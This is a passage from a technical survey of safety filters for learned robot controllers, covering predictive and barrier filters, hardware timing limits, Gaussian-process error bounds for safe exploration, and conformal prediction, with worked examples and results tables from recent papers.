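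They also prove why an early retreat helps. The limit on the disturbance only has to hold on a single level of the value function, for example wherever V = 0.3. If a drone starts with a higher V and applies the safe command when V falls to that level, V cannot drop any further, so model errors closer to the ground do not affect its safety.

To use this result in full, the filter would have to calculate the probability that the limit holds simultaneously at every state on a level. Numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 states, so during the flights the filter checked just the current state, which takes less computation. This check guarantees, with the calculated probability, that the safe command will not reduce V at that moment, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole flight.

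### Filters that keep a backup plan

A *predictive filter* avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a short plan that begins with the policy's command and ends in a forward invariant set, called the *terminal set*. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, first explain the idea for a perfect model. The filter chooses commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that

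minimise ‖u₀ − u‖,

where u is the policy's command. Every predicted state must be allowed, every command must be within the motors' limits, and the last state must lie in the terminal set. The robot carries out u₀, and the filter starts again from the new state.

Once the filter finds a plan, a plan will always exist, because after the robot carries out the first command, the rest of the plan still leads to the terminal set, and the filter can add one command that keeps the robot there. The plan can be short. To show that a car is safe, the filter only has to check that the car could brake in time, while a comfortable ride requires looking much further ahead.

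When the model is imperfect, the robot does not end up exactly where the plan predicted. Wabersich and colleagues therefore surround the plan with a tube that contains the true state with a chosen probability. They assume that the model's error stays within a known set with at least a given probability, and prove that each constraint then holds at each step with the required probability. They illustrate the method in a simulation of a car learning to follow a track.

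A related method, *model predictive shielding*, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to verify the backup policy in advance, because the simulation checks at every step whether it would succeed. The method also works with simulators in which contact causes abrupt jumps in the motion. However, long simulations may take too much time, and a policy that doesn't account for safety may trigger the backup often.

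Predictive filters still rely on the terminal set. The set of states where the robot is at rest is an easy choice, but the robot must then move slowly enough to stop by the end of every plan. Larger sets usually come from numerical approximations, and if such a set is not exactly invariant, the guarantee no longer holds. Even a subset of the viability kernel is not necessarily safe, because the robot may have to pass through states that the subset leaves out.

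Lunardi and colleagues reduce this problem for a six-joint robot arm. They prove that some planning methods remain safe even if the robot can leave the terminal set, as long as it can return within a limited number of steps without breaking a constraint. They also correct an error in their 2024 proof, which had required the wrong property of the set. They say they cannot guarantee the weaker property in practice either, so they add an emergency stop. If the filter finds no new plan, the arm continues with its last valid plan while a second processor calculates how to bring it to rest from the end of that plan.

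The four kinds of filter compare as follows.

| Filter | What the designer must supply | How it scales | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup controller and the states from which it succeeds | Well, if the backup is simple | At the edge of those states, replacing the command entirely |
| Control barrier function | The function h, a dynamics model and a disturbance limit | Little computation per step, but h is hard to find for complex robots | Early and gently with a low gain, late and abruptly with a high one |
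| Hamilton-Jacobi | A dynamics model and a disturbance limit | Exponentially worse with each state variable | As late as the assumed disturbance allows |
| Predictive | A dynamics model, an error limit and a terminal set | No grid, but a search or simulation at every step | When no safe plan begins with the proposed command |

### Filtering the footsteps of a walking robot

A walking robot has too many state variables for a grid and too many contacts for a simple barrier function. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar and colleagues therefore filter where the robot puts its feet and let a learned policy control the joints. They tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, among small obstacles it was not allowed to step on.

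The filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it generates 512 variations of the footsteps, simulates them all, and shifts the plan towards the best ones. It repeats this three times. The filter replans about three times a second, while the policy sends joint commands 50 times a second.

In simulation, the robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per run with this filter. This was fewer than with no filter, a control barrier function or a Hamilton-Jacobi filter. The last two modelled the robot as a simple steerable vehicle. Results for one of the three search methods show that more computation did not always help. "Planned violations" are planning steps in which the chosen footsteps still led to a collision in the filter's own simulation.

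| Rounds of search | Time per plan | Planned violations | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Going from three rounds to six improved the plans but increased contact by 60 percent. By the time a plan was ready, the robot had moved and the plan no longer fitted its position.

Most of the remaining contacts came from legs in mid-swing and from extra steps the policy took between the planned ones. The filter changes the policy's instructions rather than its output, so safety again depends on how a black box behaves. The search also penalises collisions instead of forbidding them, and it needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety, though all their runs on the real robot finished successfully.

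### When the filter confuses the policy

A filter can keep a robot safe but make it fail at its task. Each intervention moves the robot away from where the policy's commands would have taken it, which can cause distribution shift. The policy may then give poor commands in unfamiliar states, leading to further interventions.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real robot arm. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. A control barrier function kept the gripper away from the obstacle. They trained three versions of each model, each on 200 demonstrations per task. In the first version, every demonstration took the direct path. In the second, 150 of the 200 varied the path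 with no obstacle in the way. In the third, 150 steered around an obstacle in several ways. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
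| Around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in every trial, but the arm usually failed to finish the task when the policy had been trained on direct-path demonstrations. Varied demonstrations largely solved this, even when none of them showed an obstacle in the way. The filter was still needed, because without it π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in only 80 percent of trials after training on varied paths and 65 percent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent. The filter represented only the gripper and the obstacle, each as an ellipsoid, so its guarantee did not extend to the rest of the arm.

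Another remedy is to brake along the policy's planned path, which keeps the robot in familiar states. Huang and colleagues note that braking cannot take the robot around an obstacle that blocks the path.

The policy can also learn with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy trained in simulation with the filter active and kept it afterwards. It won 76.5 percent of its simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0 percent.

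Four other methods trained without a filter. Adding one after training raised their safe rates by 3 to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, and none won more than 54 percent of its games. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut one method's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent without making it any safer. The policies kept proposing unsafe commands, and the filter's constant corrections made them play worse.

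A filter can slow learning early in training. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, its interventions had this effect because the drone's motion under the filter's commands revealed little about the policy's own commands. Wu and colleagues observed the opposite in their game, where feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the filter than without it. They attribute this to the filter preventing falls and other failures, which let training focus on winning.

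Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, which corrects every unsafe command and leaves every safe one unchanged, does not hurt performance in competition between safe players. Suppose two policies train with such filters until neither can do better by changing its strategy. If one could still gain by switching to a safe strategy without the filter, it could make the same gain with the filter, which would not alter that strategy. This contradicts the assumption that neither could improve.

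The real filter was a learned network and was imperfect, with violations in 10 percent of games. Against a human opponent, the robot reached the line in seven of ten attacks and held the human off in seven of ten defences, with three safety violations in total. The best of the other methods succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but Wu and colleagues ran those methods without a filter, so the hardware trials do not separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of simply having one.

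### What voids the proof on hardware

A filter's proof assumes that the computer has the exact state, reacts immediately and can apply any command the filter outputs. The robot at the wall shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Its filter requires u ≥ D − 2x, with D = 0.3 m/s.

**Actuator limits.** At the wall, the filter may need to command 0.3 m/s away from it. If the motors can manage only 0.2 m/s, no available command satisfies the constraint, and the quadratic program has no solution. Reducing the command to 0.2 m/s would violate the constraint. The designer has to account for the motors' limits when constructing h. Hamilton-Jacobi and predictive filters include these limits in their calculations.

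**State-estimation error.** If the sensors overestimate the distance by 0.05 m, the robot can end up 0.05 m beyond the wall's surface. A designer who knows the maximum error can subtract it from every reading. At a measured distance of 0.5 m, the filter then allows −0.6 m/s instead of −0.7 m/s.

When the filter commands −0.7 m/s and the disturbance adds −0.3 m/s, the robot approaches the wall at 1 m/s. A position reading delayed by 0.1 s is then wrong by 0.1 m, twice the error in the previous example.

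**Sampling.** The proof assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next update. At a distance of x metres from the wall, the filter allows the robot to approach at up to 2x metres per second. If the robot holds that speed, it reaches the wall in half a second, so the filter must update at least every 0.5 seconds. A higher gain allows a faster approach and so requires more frequent updates.

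**Missed deadlines.** A filter that updates every 0.2 seconds meets this condition. If it misses two updates in a row, the old command stays in force for 0.6 seconds, and a robot that started 0.5 m away can hit the wall. El Mabsout explains that modern robots often run several tasks on shared processors, and these tasks can delay one another. The smARTflight project, which he describes, found that standard drone software ran its control loop at noticeably irregular intervals. A scheduler that prioritized critical tasks improved the drone's response time by 60 percent in some scenarios.

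A filter also needs a fallback for when its calculation fails. *Physical AI* lists this among the requirements of a working filter, along with enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. The emergency stop designed by Lunardi and colleagues is one such fallback, but the second processor must finish before the arm reaches the end of its last valid plan. They consider this probably the most critical assumption in their proof. Allowing only short stopping manoeuvres makes the deadline easier to meet but shrinks the safe set, which reduces the arm's performance.

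## When can a Gaussian process say how wrong it may be?

Most safety filters need a limit on the dynamics model's error. A *Gaussian process* is a popular source for this limit because each of its predictions comes with an uncertainty, which is small near the data and grows farther away. Fisac and colleagues used one in a safety filter to estimate how hard the air might push on their drone. Turning the uncertainty into a guarantee requires a theorem that depends on a number engineers rarely have.

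### A prediction with an uncertainty

A Gaussian process starts from a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The most common is the *squared-exponential* kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where the *length scale* ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar.

Suppose an engineer wants to learn how the push of the air on the drone varies with height, and chooses ℓ = 0.5 m. Before any measurement, the model predicts a push of zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at every height. The drone then measures a push y₁ at height x₁, with noise of variance λ. The prediction μ and its standard deviation σ become

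μ(x) = k(x, x₁)y₁/(1 + λ) and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + λ).

For several measurements, let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured heights, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and those heights, and y the list of measured pushes. Then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The table gives μ ± σ in m/s² when the drone measures 0.5 at a height of 1 m and then 0.9 at 0.5 m, with λ = 0.01.

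| Height | After one measurement | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
| 0.75 m | 0.44 ± 0.48 | 0.76 ± 0.19 |
| 0.5 m | 0.30 ± 0.80 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| 0.25 m | 0.16 ± 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |

The formula for σ depends on the kernel and on where the drone measured, but not on the measured values y. If the second measurement had been −3 instead of 0.9, every σ in the table would be the same. The uncertainty therefore does not increase if the push changes faster than the kernel implies.

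### From uncertainty to a bound

If someone had drawn the true function at random from the Gaussian process, its value at any one height would lie within 1.96σ of the prediction with 95 percent probability. A safety proof needs something stronger. The push is one fixed function, and the bound has to hold at every height and after every measurement at once:

Pr(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, at all times) ≥ 1 − δ.

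No finite β can achieve this for every possible f, so the theorem assumes a limit B on the complexity of f, measured by its *RKHS norm*. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that can be built from the kernel. The norm is large if a function takes large values or varies quickly compared with the length scale. With ℓ = 0.5 m, a push that is 0.5 m/s² at two heights 10 cm apart can have a norm of about 0.5, while a push that swings from 0.5 to −0.5 m/s² over the same 10 cm has a norm of at least 5. For this kernel, a function whose norm is at most B also stays between −B and B.

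Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a value of β that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and the determinant grows as the measurements reveal more about f. For the drone's two measurements, let R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and B = 2. Then β = 2 + 4.24 = 6.24. At 0.75 m, the error could be as large as 6.24 × 0.19 ≈ 1.19 m/s², so the push could reach 0.76 + 1.19 = 1.95 m/s². This is hardly better than the 2 m/s² limit the drone assumed before it had any data. With β = 2, the limit would be 1.14 m/s² and the drone could brake later, but the theorem would no longer apply.

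### Exploring only where it is provably safe

The bound can tell a robot which experiments are safe to try. *SafeOpt*, an algorithm from 2015, does this for settings such as the gain of a controller. Each test of a setting x returns a noisy score f(x), and the score must never fall below a threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from and a Lipschitz constant L for the score. If the lower end of the Gaussian process's band at a safe setting x is l(x), then a new setting x′ is also safe when

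l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and the score at a gain of 1.0 is at least 0.6. All gains from 0.7 to 1.3 are then safe. If a test at 1.3 shows a score of at least 0.8, the safe range extends to 1.7. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest band among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. It can find the best setting reachable in this way, but not a better one on the far side of an unsafe region.

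Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply the same idea to a robot's dynamics. Their robot must stay in the *region of attraction* of its policy, a forward invariant set from which the policy always brings it to the target. They take a Lyapunov function V and check a grid of states. At each one, the value of V at the next step must be lower than the present value even in the worst case the Gaussian process allows:

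V(μ(x)) + L_V βσ(x) < V(x) − m,

where μ(x) is the predicted next state, L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and the margin m covers the states between grid points. If V is 1.00 now, the predicted value is 0.90 and m is 0.02, the state passes when the uncertainty term is 0.06 and fails when it is 0.10.

Of the commands that provably keep it in the region, the robot then tries the one it is least certain about. The new measurement shrinks σ, so more states pass the check and the region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the method computes lies inside the true one. The proof requires a known Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants, a norm limit and an initial policy that works near the target. The policy can be a neural network if its Lipschitz constant is known.

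Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The nominal model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown much larger and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. They considered the theorem's β too cautious and set it to 2. They note that the check then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once.

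SafeOpt also has to reset the robot after each test. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The robot plans a path that is safe under every dynamics model within the bound and that leads to an informative state under at least one of them. It learns from that state if it gets there, and from the deviation if it doesn't. The proof still assumes a known norm limit.

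### What happens when engineers choose β by hand

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of replaces the theorem's β with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

One experiment tested the 2σ heuristic on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, a Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to each of 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, to check whether the function stayed within 2σ of the prediction everywhere. On average, it did not in 27 percent of cases. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so a designer could not assume that a heuristic that worked for one function would work for another.

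A function can leave the band without causing an accident, because SafeOpt may never test a setting where this matters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. "Performance" is how far the final setting's score got from the safety threshold toward the best possible score.

| | β = 2 | Theorem's β, norm limit 2.5 | Theorem's β, norm limit 10 (correct) | Theorem's β, norm limit 20 |
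|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that could not start exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Runs with an unsafe test | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

The theorem's β was safe when the norm limit was correct or too high. With a limit of 2.5, which was too low, the average failure rate was still below the permitted 1 percent, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the permitted one. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and an engineer works with only one, so a low average is not enough. Setting the limit at twice the true value was safe, but it left more than two thirds of the runs stuck at the start.

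So the limit has to be nearly right, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive one. Engineers cannot calculate the norm from a robot's mass or its greatest force. As with a Lipschitz constant, measurements give only a lower limit. If the drone's two measurements were exact, they would show that the norm is at least 0.9, but it could be 50. Engineers cannot find a good value by trial and error either, because the failed trials would be the accidents they want to avoid.

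Heuristic values of β have worked in many experiments on real robots, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. They object to calling the result guaranteed.

### Two ways to do without a known norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, *LoSBO*, relies on the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a test at x gives the score y, another setting x′ is safe if

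y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

If a gain scores 0.9 with E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, every gain within 0.4 of it is safe. This is because the true score at x is at least y − E, and it cannot fall by more than L|x − x′| between x and x′. The result is certain if L and E are right. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe gain to test next, so a poor β can waste tests without making any of them unsafe.

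In the same experiment, LoSBO made no unsafe tests and reached a performance of 90.9 percent, better than any version of SafeOpt. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions, which are unknown for a real robot, and added 10 percent. They argue that engineers can at least reason about L using physics or a detailed simulator, because it is a rate of change. LoSBO also comes without a proof that it will explore well.

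Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and they estimate the norm from data instead. After each test, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and sorts them by norm. It can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next largest as its estimate, while still giving 99 percent confidence that the estimate has a 90 percent probability of being high enough.

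This works if the true norm behaves like another draw from the same random generator. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody can access the process by which nature produces functions, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two, but they had built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, which favours the method.

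They also tuned corrections to learned policies for six simulated robots, adjusting up to eight parameters. Their method improved all six without an unsafe test, whereas SafeOpt often failed when its norm limit was low and made little progress when it was high. On a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, the method improved two controller gains in 30 tests, all of them safe. For their settings, the theorem guarantees that an entire run is safe with about 89 percent probability, so the experiments were safer than the guarantee required.

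### When the kernel is wrong

Even a correct norm limit applies to one particular kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues kept the theorem's β but made the length scale four times too long, unsafe tests occurred again.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kernels on two simulated systems. In one, the unknown part of the dynamics was the square of a speed. The other was a set of three connected water tanks. The kernels included *Matérn* kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel does. Matérn-3/2 allows rougher functions than Matérn-5/2. "Coverage" is the share of test points that fell inside intervals meant to contain 95 percent of them.

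| Kernel | Coverage, squared speed | Typical error, squared speed | Coverage, second tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 34.0% | 0.23 | 54.3% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 74.5% | 0.38 | 93.6% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 27.0% | 0.84 | 99.9% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 100% | 0.00 | 81.5% |

On the first system, the squared-exponential kernel predicted better than either Matérn kernel, yet its intervals missed two thirds of the test points, and its typical error was more than five times its average σ. Choosing the kernel by accuracy alone would therefore have given badly misleading uncertainties. A rougher kernel does not reliably fix this, since Matérn-3/2 had the lowest coverage on one system and the highest on the other. These intervals multiply σ by 1.96 rather than by the theorem's β, so the low coverage shows that a fixed multiple of σ can fail badly but does not contradict the theorem.

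Tonini and colleagues then let a controller explore the first system and update its model as it went. The controller broke no limit in any of the twelve rounds, even though coverage was only 37 percent in the first three. Accurate uncertainties therefore can't explain why it stayed safe in those early rounds. Coverage reached 100 percent once the model had 1,000 measurements, and the provably safe set grew by about 28 percent over the whole run. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking coverage on separate data and enlarging σ where it falls short. Conformal prediction turns this step into a guarantee without assuming smoothness.

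### Tighter bounds

The theorem's error bound can be larger than necessary. At a height of 3 m, far from both of the drone's measurements, σ is almost 1, so the bound is about 6.2 m/s². Yet a norm limit of 2 already implies that the push cannot exceed 2 m/s² anywhere. The bound is too large because β includes an allowance for measurement noise, and this allowance multiplies σ even where there are no measurements.

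*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound with separate terms for missing data and noise. The first term is proportional to B, and the second becomes small far from the data. The bound was tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting tested, with one to three input variables, and the advantage grew with the number of variables. It also applies to noise that is correlated or has more extreme values than a bell curve. In a simulated control task with 1,000 measurements, a controller using this bound found a provably safe command in more states than it did with either of two older bounds.

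*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) calculates the tightest possible bounds for noise with a firm limit. The bounds are the smallest and largest values at x among all functions that satisfy the norm limit and fit the measurements. The calculation involves no probability. In an example based on a quadrotor in wind, computing the exact bounds took 0.7 seconds on average with 100 measurements and about 300 seconds with 1,000. A drone that updates its commands 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds for each update. Faster approximations give bounds that are still valid but looser.

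Both bounds still require the norm limit B. They are less conservative for a given B, but they do not help an engineer find B.

### The cost of data and dimensions

The time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. *Sparse* versions summarise the data with a few representative points. In the water tanks, Tonini and colleagues measured 66.5 seconds for the exact model with 200 measurements and 0.03 seconds for a sparse one with 20 representative points. But coverage in the second tank fell from 100 to 83.5 percent, so the sparse model also changed the uncertainty that the safety argument depends on.

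Additional variables make each measurement less informative. A measurement half a length scale away in one variable reduced the drone's σ from 1 to 0.48. If the new state differs by half a length scale in each of twelve variables, σ falls only to 0.98. SafeOpt and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues also check safety on grids, and Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt impractical beyond about three variables. They offer a version of LoSBO that needs no grid, and Tokmak and colleagues search small cubes around earlier tests instead of one large grid.

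Gaussian processes with a squared-exponential kernel are universal approximators, as neural networks are, but the guarantee covers only functions with a norm of at most B. If a push has a sharp corner as a function of height, it has no finite norm under this kernel, so no value of B covers it, even though smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily well. Raising B admits more functions but widens the band, most of all where data are scarce.

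Restricting a Gaussian process to a narrow class of functions can improve or worsen its predictions. The quadratic kernel in Tonini and colleagues' comparison can express nothing more complicated than a parabola. When the true function was a parabola, the kernel's error was practically zero and its intervals covered every test point. On the first water tank, its typical error was 2.95, compared with 0.40 to 0.65 for the other seven kernels.

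## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a moving robot?

An engineer can bound a Gaussian process's error only if they know how complicated the true function may be. *Conformal prediction* doesn't require that knowledge. The engineer measures a finished model's errors on data it did not train on, then uses them to derive a bound that holds for the next error with a chosen probability. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method over several decades.

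### Ninety-nine errors and one more

In the simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, the engineer trains the model on one part of the data and uses the rest, the calibration data, to compute n errors. For the drone, an error is the gap between the measured push of the air and the predicted one. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the kth smallest as the bound, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

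Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a miss rate of 10 percent, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 m/s², the probability that the next push will be within 0.4 m/s² of the prediction is at least 90 percent.

This follows from where the next error ranks when it is added to the 99 old ones. If every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most 10 percent.

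The argument needs enough data for the chosen miss rate. With only eight errors, the bound would have to be the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so there is no finite bound. A miss rate of 10⁻⁸ would require almost 100 million errors, so proving that failures are rare still takes a lot of data with conformal prediction.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model, so the model can be a neural network of any size. But a poor model gets a wide bound. If the drone's model predicts a push of 0.5 m/s² and the bound is 1.5 m/s², the push could reach 2 m/s², and the drone must brake as early as it did with no model.

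### When the order of the data matters

The proof requires the calibration errors and the new error to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive errors in a single flight usually are not, because a gust produces several large errors in a row. An engineer can avoid this problem by treating each flight as one data point and recording 99 flights in the same conditions with the same policy.

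If conditions change after calibration, coverage can fall far below its target. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, measured this for image classifiers, where the method outputs a set of possible labels instead of an interval. They calibrated a classifier of handwritten digits on clean images so that the set would contain the right digit 80 percent of the time. On altered and increasingly noisy images, coverage fell to 72, 37 and 24 percent. Calibrating on labelled images with the strongest noise restored coverage to 80 percent, but the sets then contained 5.5 of the ten digits on average. The original calibration had not revealed that the classifier was nearly useless on these images.

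### What a 90 percent bound leaves out

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across situations. Suppose nine flights in ten are in calm air and the tenth is in gusts. A bound that holds in every calm flight and fails in every gusty one has 90 percent coverage, even though the drone needs the bound most in gusts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage in each individual situation for arbitrary continuous distributions. An engineer can calibrate separately for calm and gusty air, but must then collect enough flights of each kind.

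The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of calibration data, and an engineer has only one set. If the errors vary continuously, the 90th smallest of 99 errors covers at least 90 percent of new errors in only about 54 percent of calibration sets. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule that also limits the risk of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage below the target. To be 90 percent confident of at least 90 percent coverage, the engineer would use the 94th smallest error instead.

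A bound that holds for each prediction with high probability can still fail many times during a flight. A robot that makes 100 predictions a second with a miss rate of 5 percent will average five misses a second. To cover the whole flight, the engineer can score each calibration flight by its largest error. The 90th smallest of 99 such scores then bounds every error in a new flight with 90 percent probability. This requires much more data, since each flight supplies only one score, and the bound is wider because it must cover the worst moment of the flight.

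The score can also allow for some failures. Cherenson and Panagou consider a mission in which at least four of five robots must track a target accurately. The score is then the second-largest of the five robots' errors. These errors may depend on one another as long as the missions are independent.

A bound that holds for a whole run can give a safety guarantee. The barrier filter for the robot near a wall needed a limit D on the disturbance. If the disturbance stays within D throughout 90 percent of runs, the filter's proof applies to those runs, so the robot stays clear of the wall in at least 90 percent of all runs. The guarantee requires that the filter can always find an allowed command and that the new runs resemble the calibration runs.

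### Adjusting the bound at every step

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the requirement of exchangeability. It recomputes the bound at each step from the errors so far, using a working miss rate αₜ that it adjusts after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the bound, while a correct bound raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel when there is one miss for every four correct bounds, which is a miss rate of 20 percent.

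For any sequence of data, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT).

If αₜ starts at 0.2, this is 17/T, so the miss rate could be as high as 37 percent over the first 100 steps, but no more than 21.7 percent over the first 1,000.

The theorem limits how many misses accumulate, but they may still come in bursts. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a correct bound raises αₜ by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045. If αₜ starts at 0.1 and the bound then holds for 160 steps, αₜ climbs to 0.9. Up to 20 misses in a row can follow before αₜ falls to zero and the bound becomes infinitely wide. For a drone that sends 50 commands a second, that is 0.4 seconds without a valid bound, possibly just before landing. The adjustment can make this timing more likely, because many correct bounds in calm air high up narrow the bound just before the drone meets the more complicated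 forces near the ground.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method in a safety filter called *ACoFi*. A neural network that has learned an approximate Hamilton-Jacobi value function from camera images predicts how safe a proposed command is. After the robot moves, the filter computes an updated value from the next image and records how much the prediction overestimated it. These errors determine a margin, which the filter subtracts from its next prediction. If the result is too low, a learned safe policy takes over.

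The tests of ACoFi used two simulations, a small car steering around two obstacles and a harder navigation task called CarGoal. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the learned safety value was below its limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first simulation and 1,000 in CarGoal.

| Test | No filter | Filter with fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same motion as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
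| Car, random steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, random speed errors | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, both kinds of error | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal, α = 0.1 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

In CarGoal, both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the robot reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. At α = 0.2, ACoFi matched the fixed threshold's 1.2 goals with about a quarter of the violations.

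ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, at most a share α of its lower limits on the next safety value are wrong. This does not guarantee safety, because the filter checks each limit against the same network's value at the next step, not against the true distance to an obstacle. If the network fails to detect an obstacle in both images, the two values agree and the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee, and they do not certify that the learned safe policy is safe.

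### Bounding a model that changes in flight

A robot that updates its dynamics model as it moves cannot directly measure the model's error, because its sensors measure its state and the error is in how fast the state changes. Its planner also needs a bound on this error that holds for the whole of the next plan. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called *SI-OCP*.

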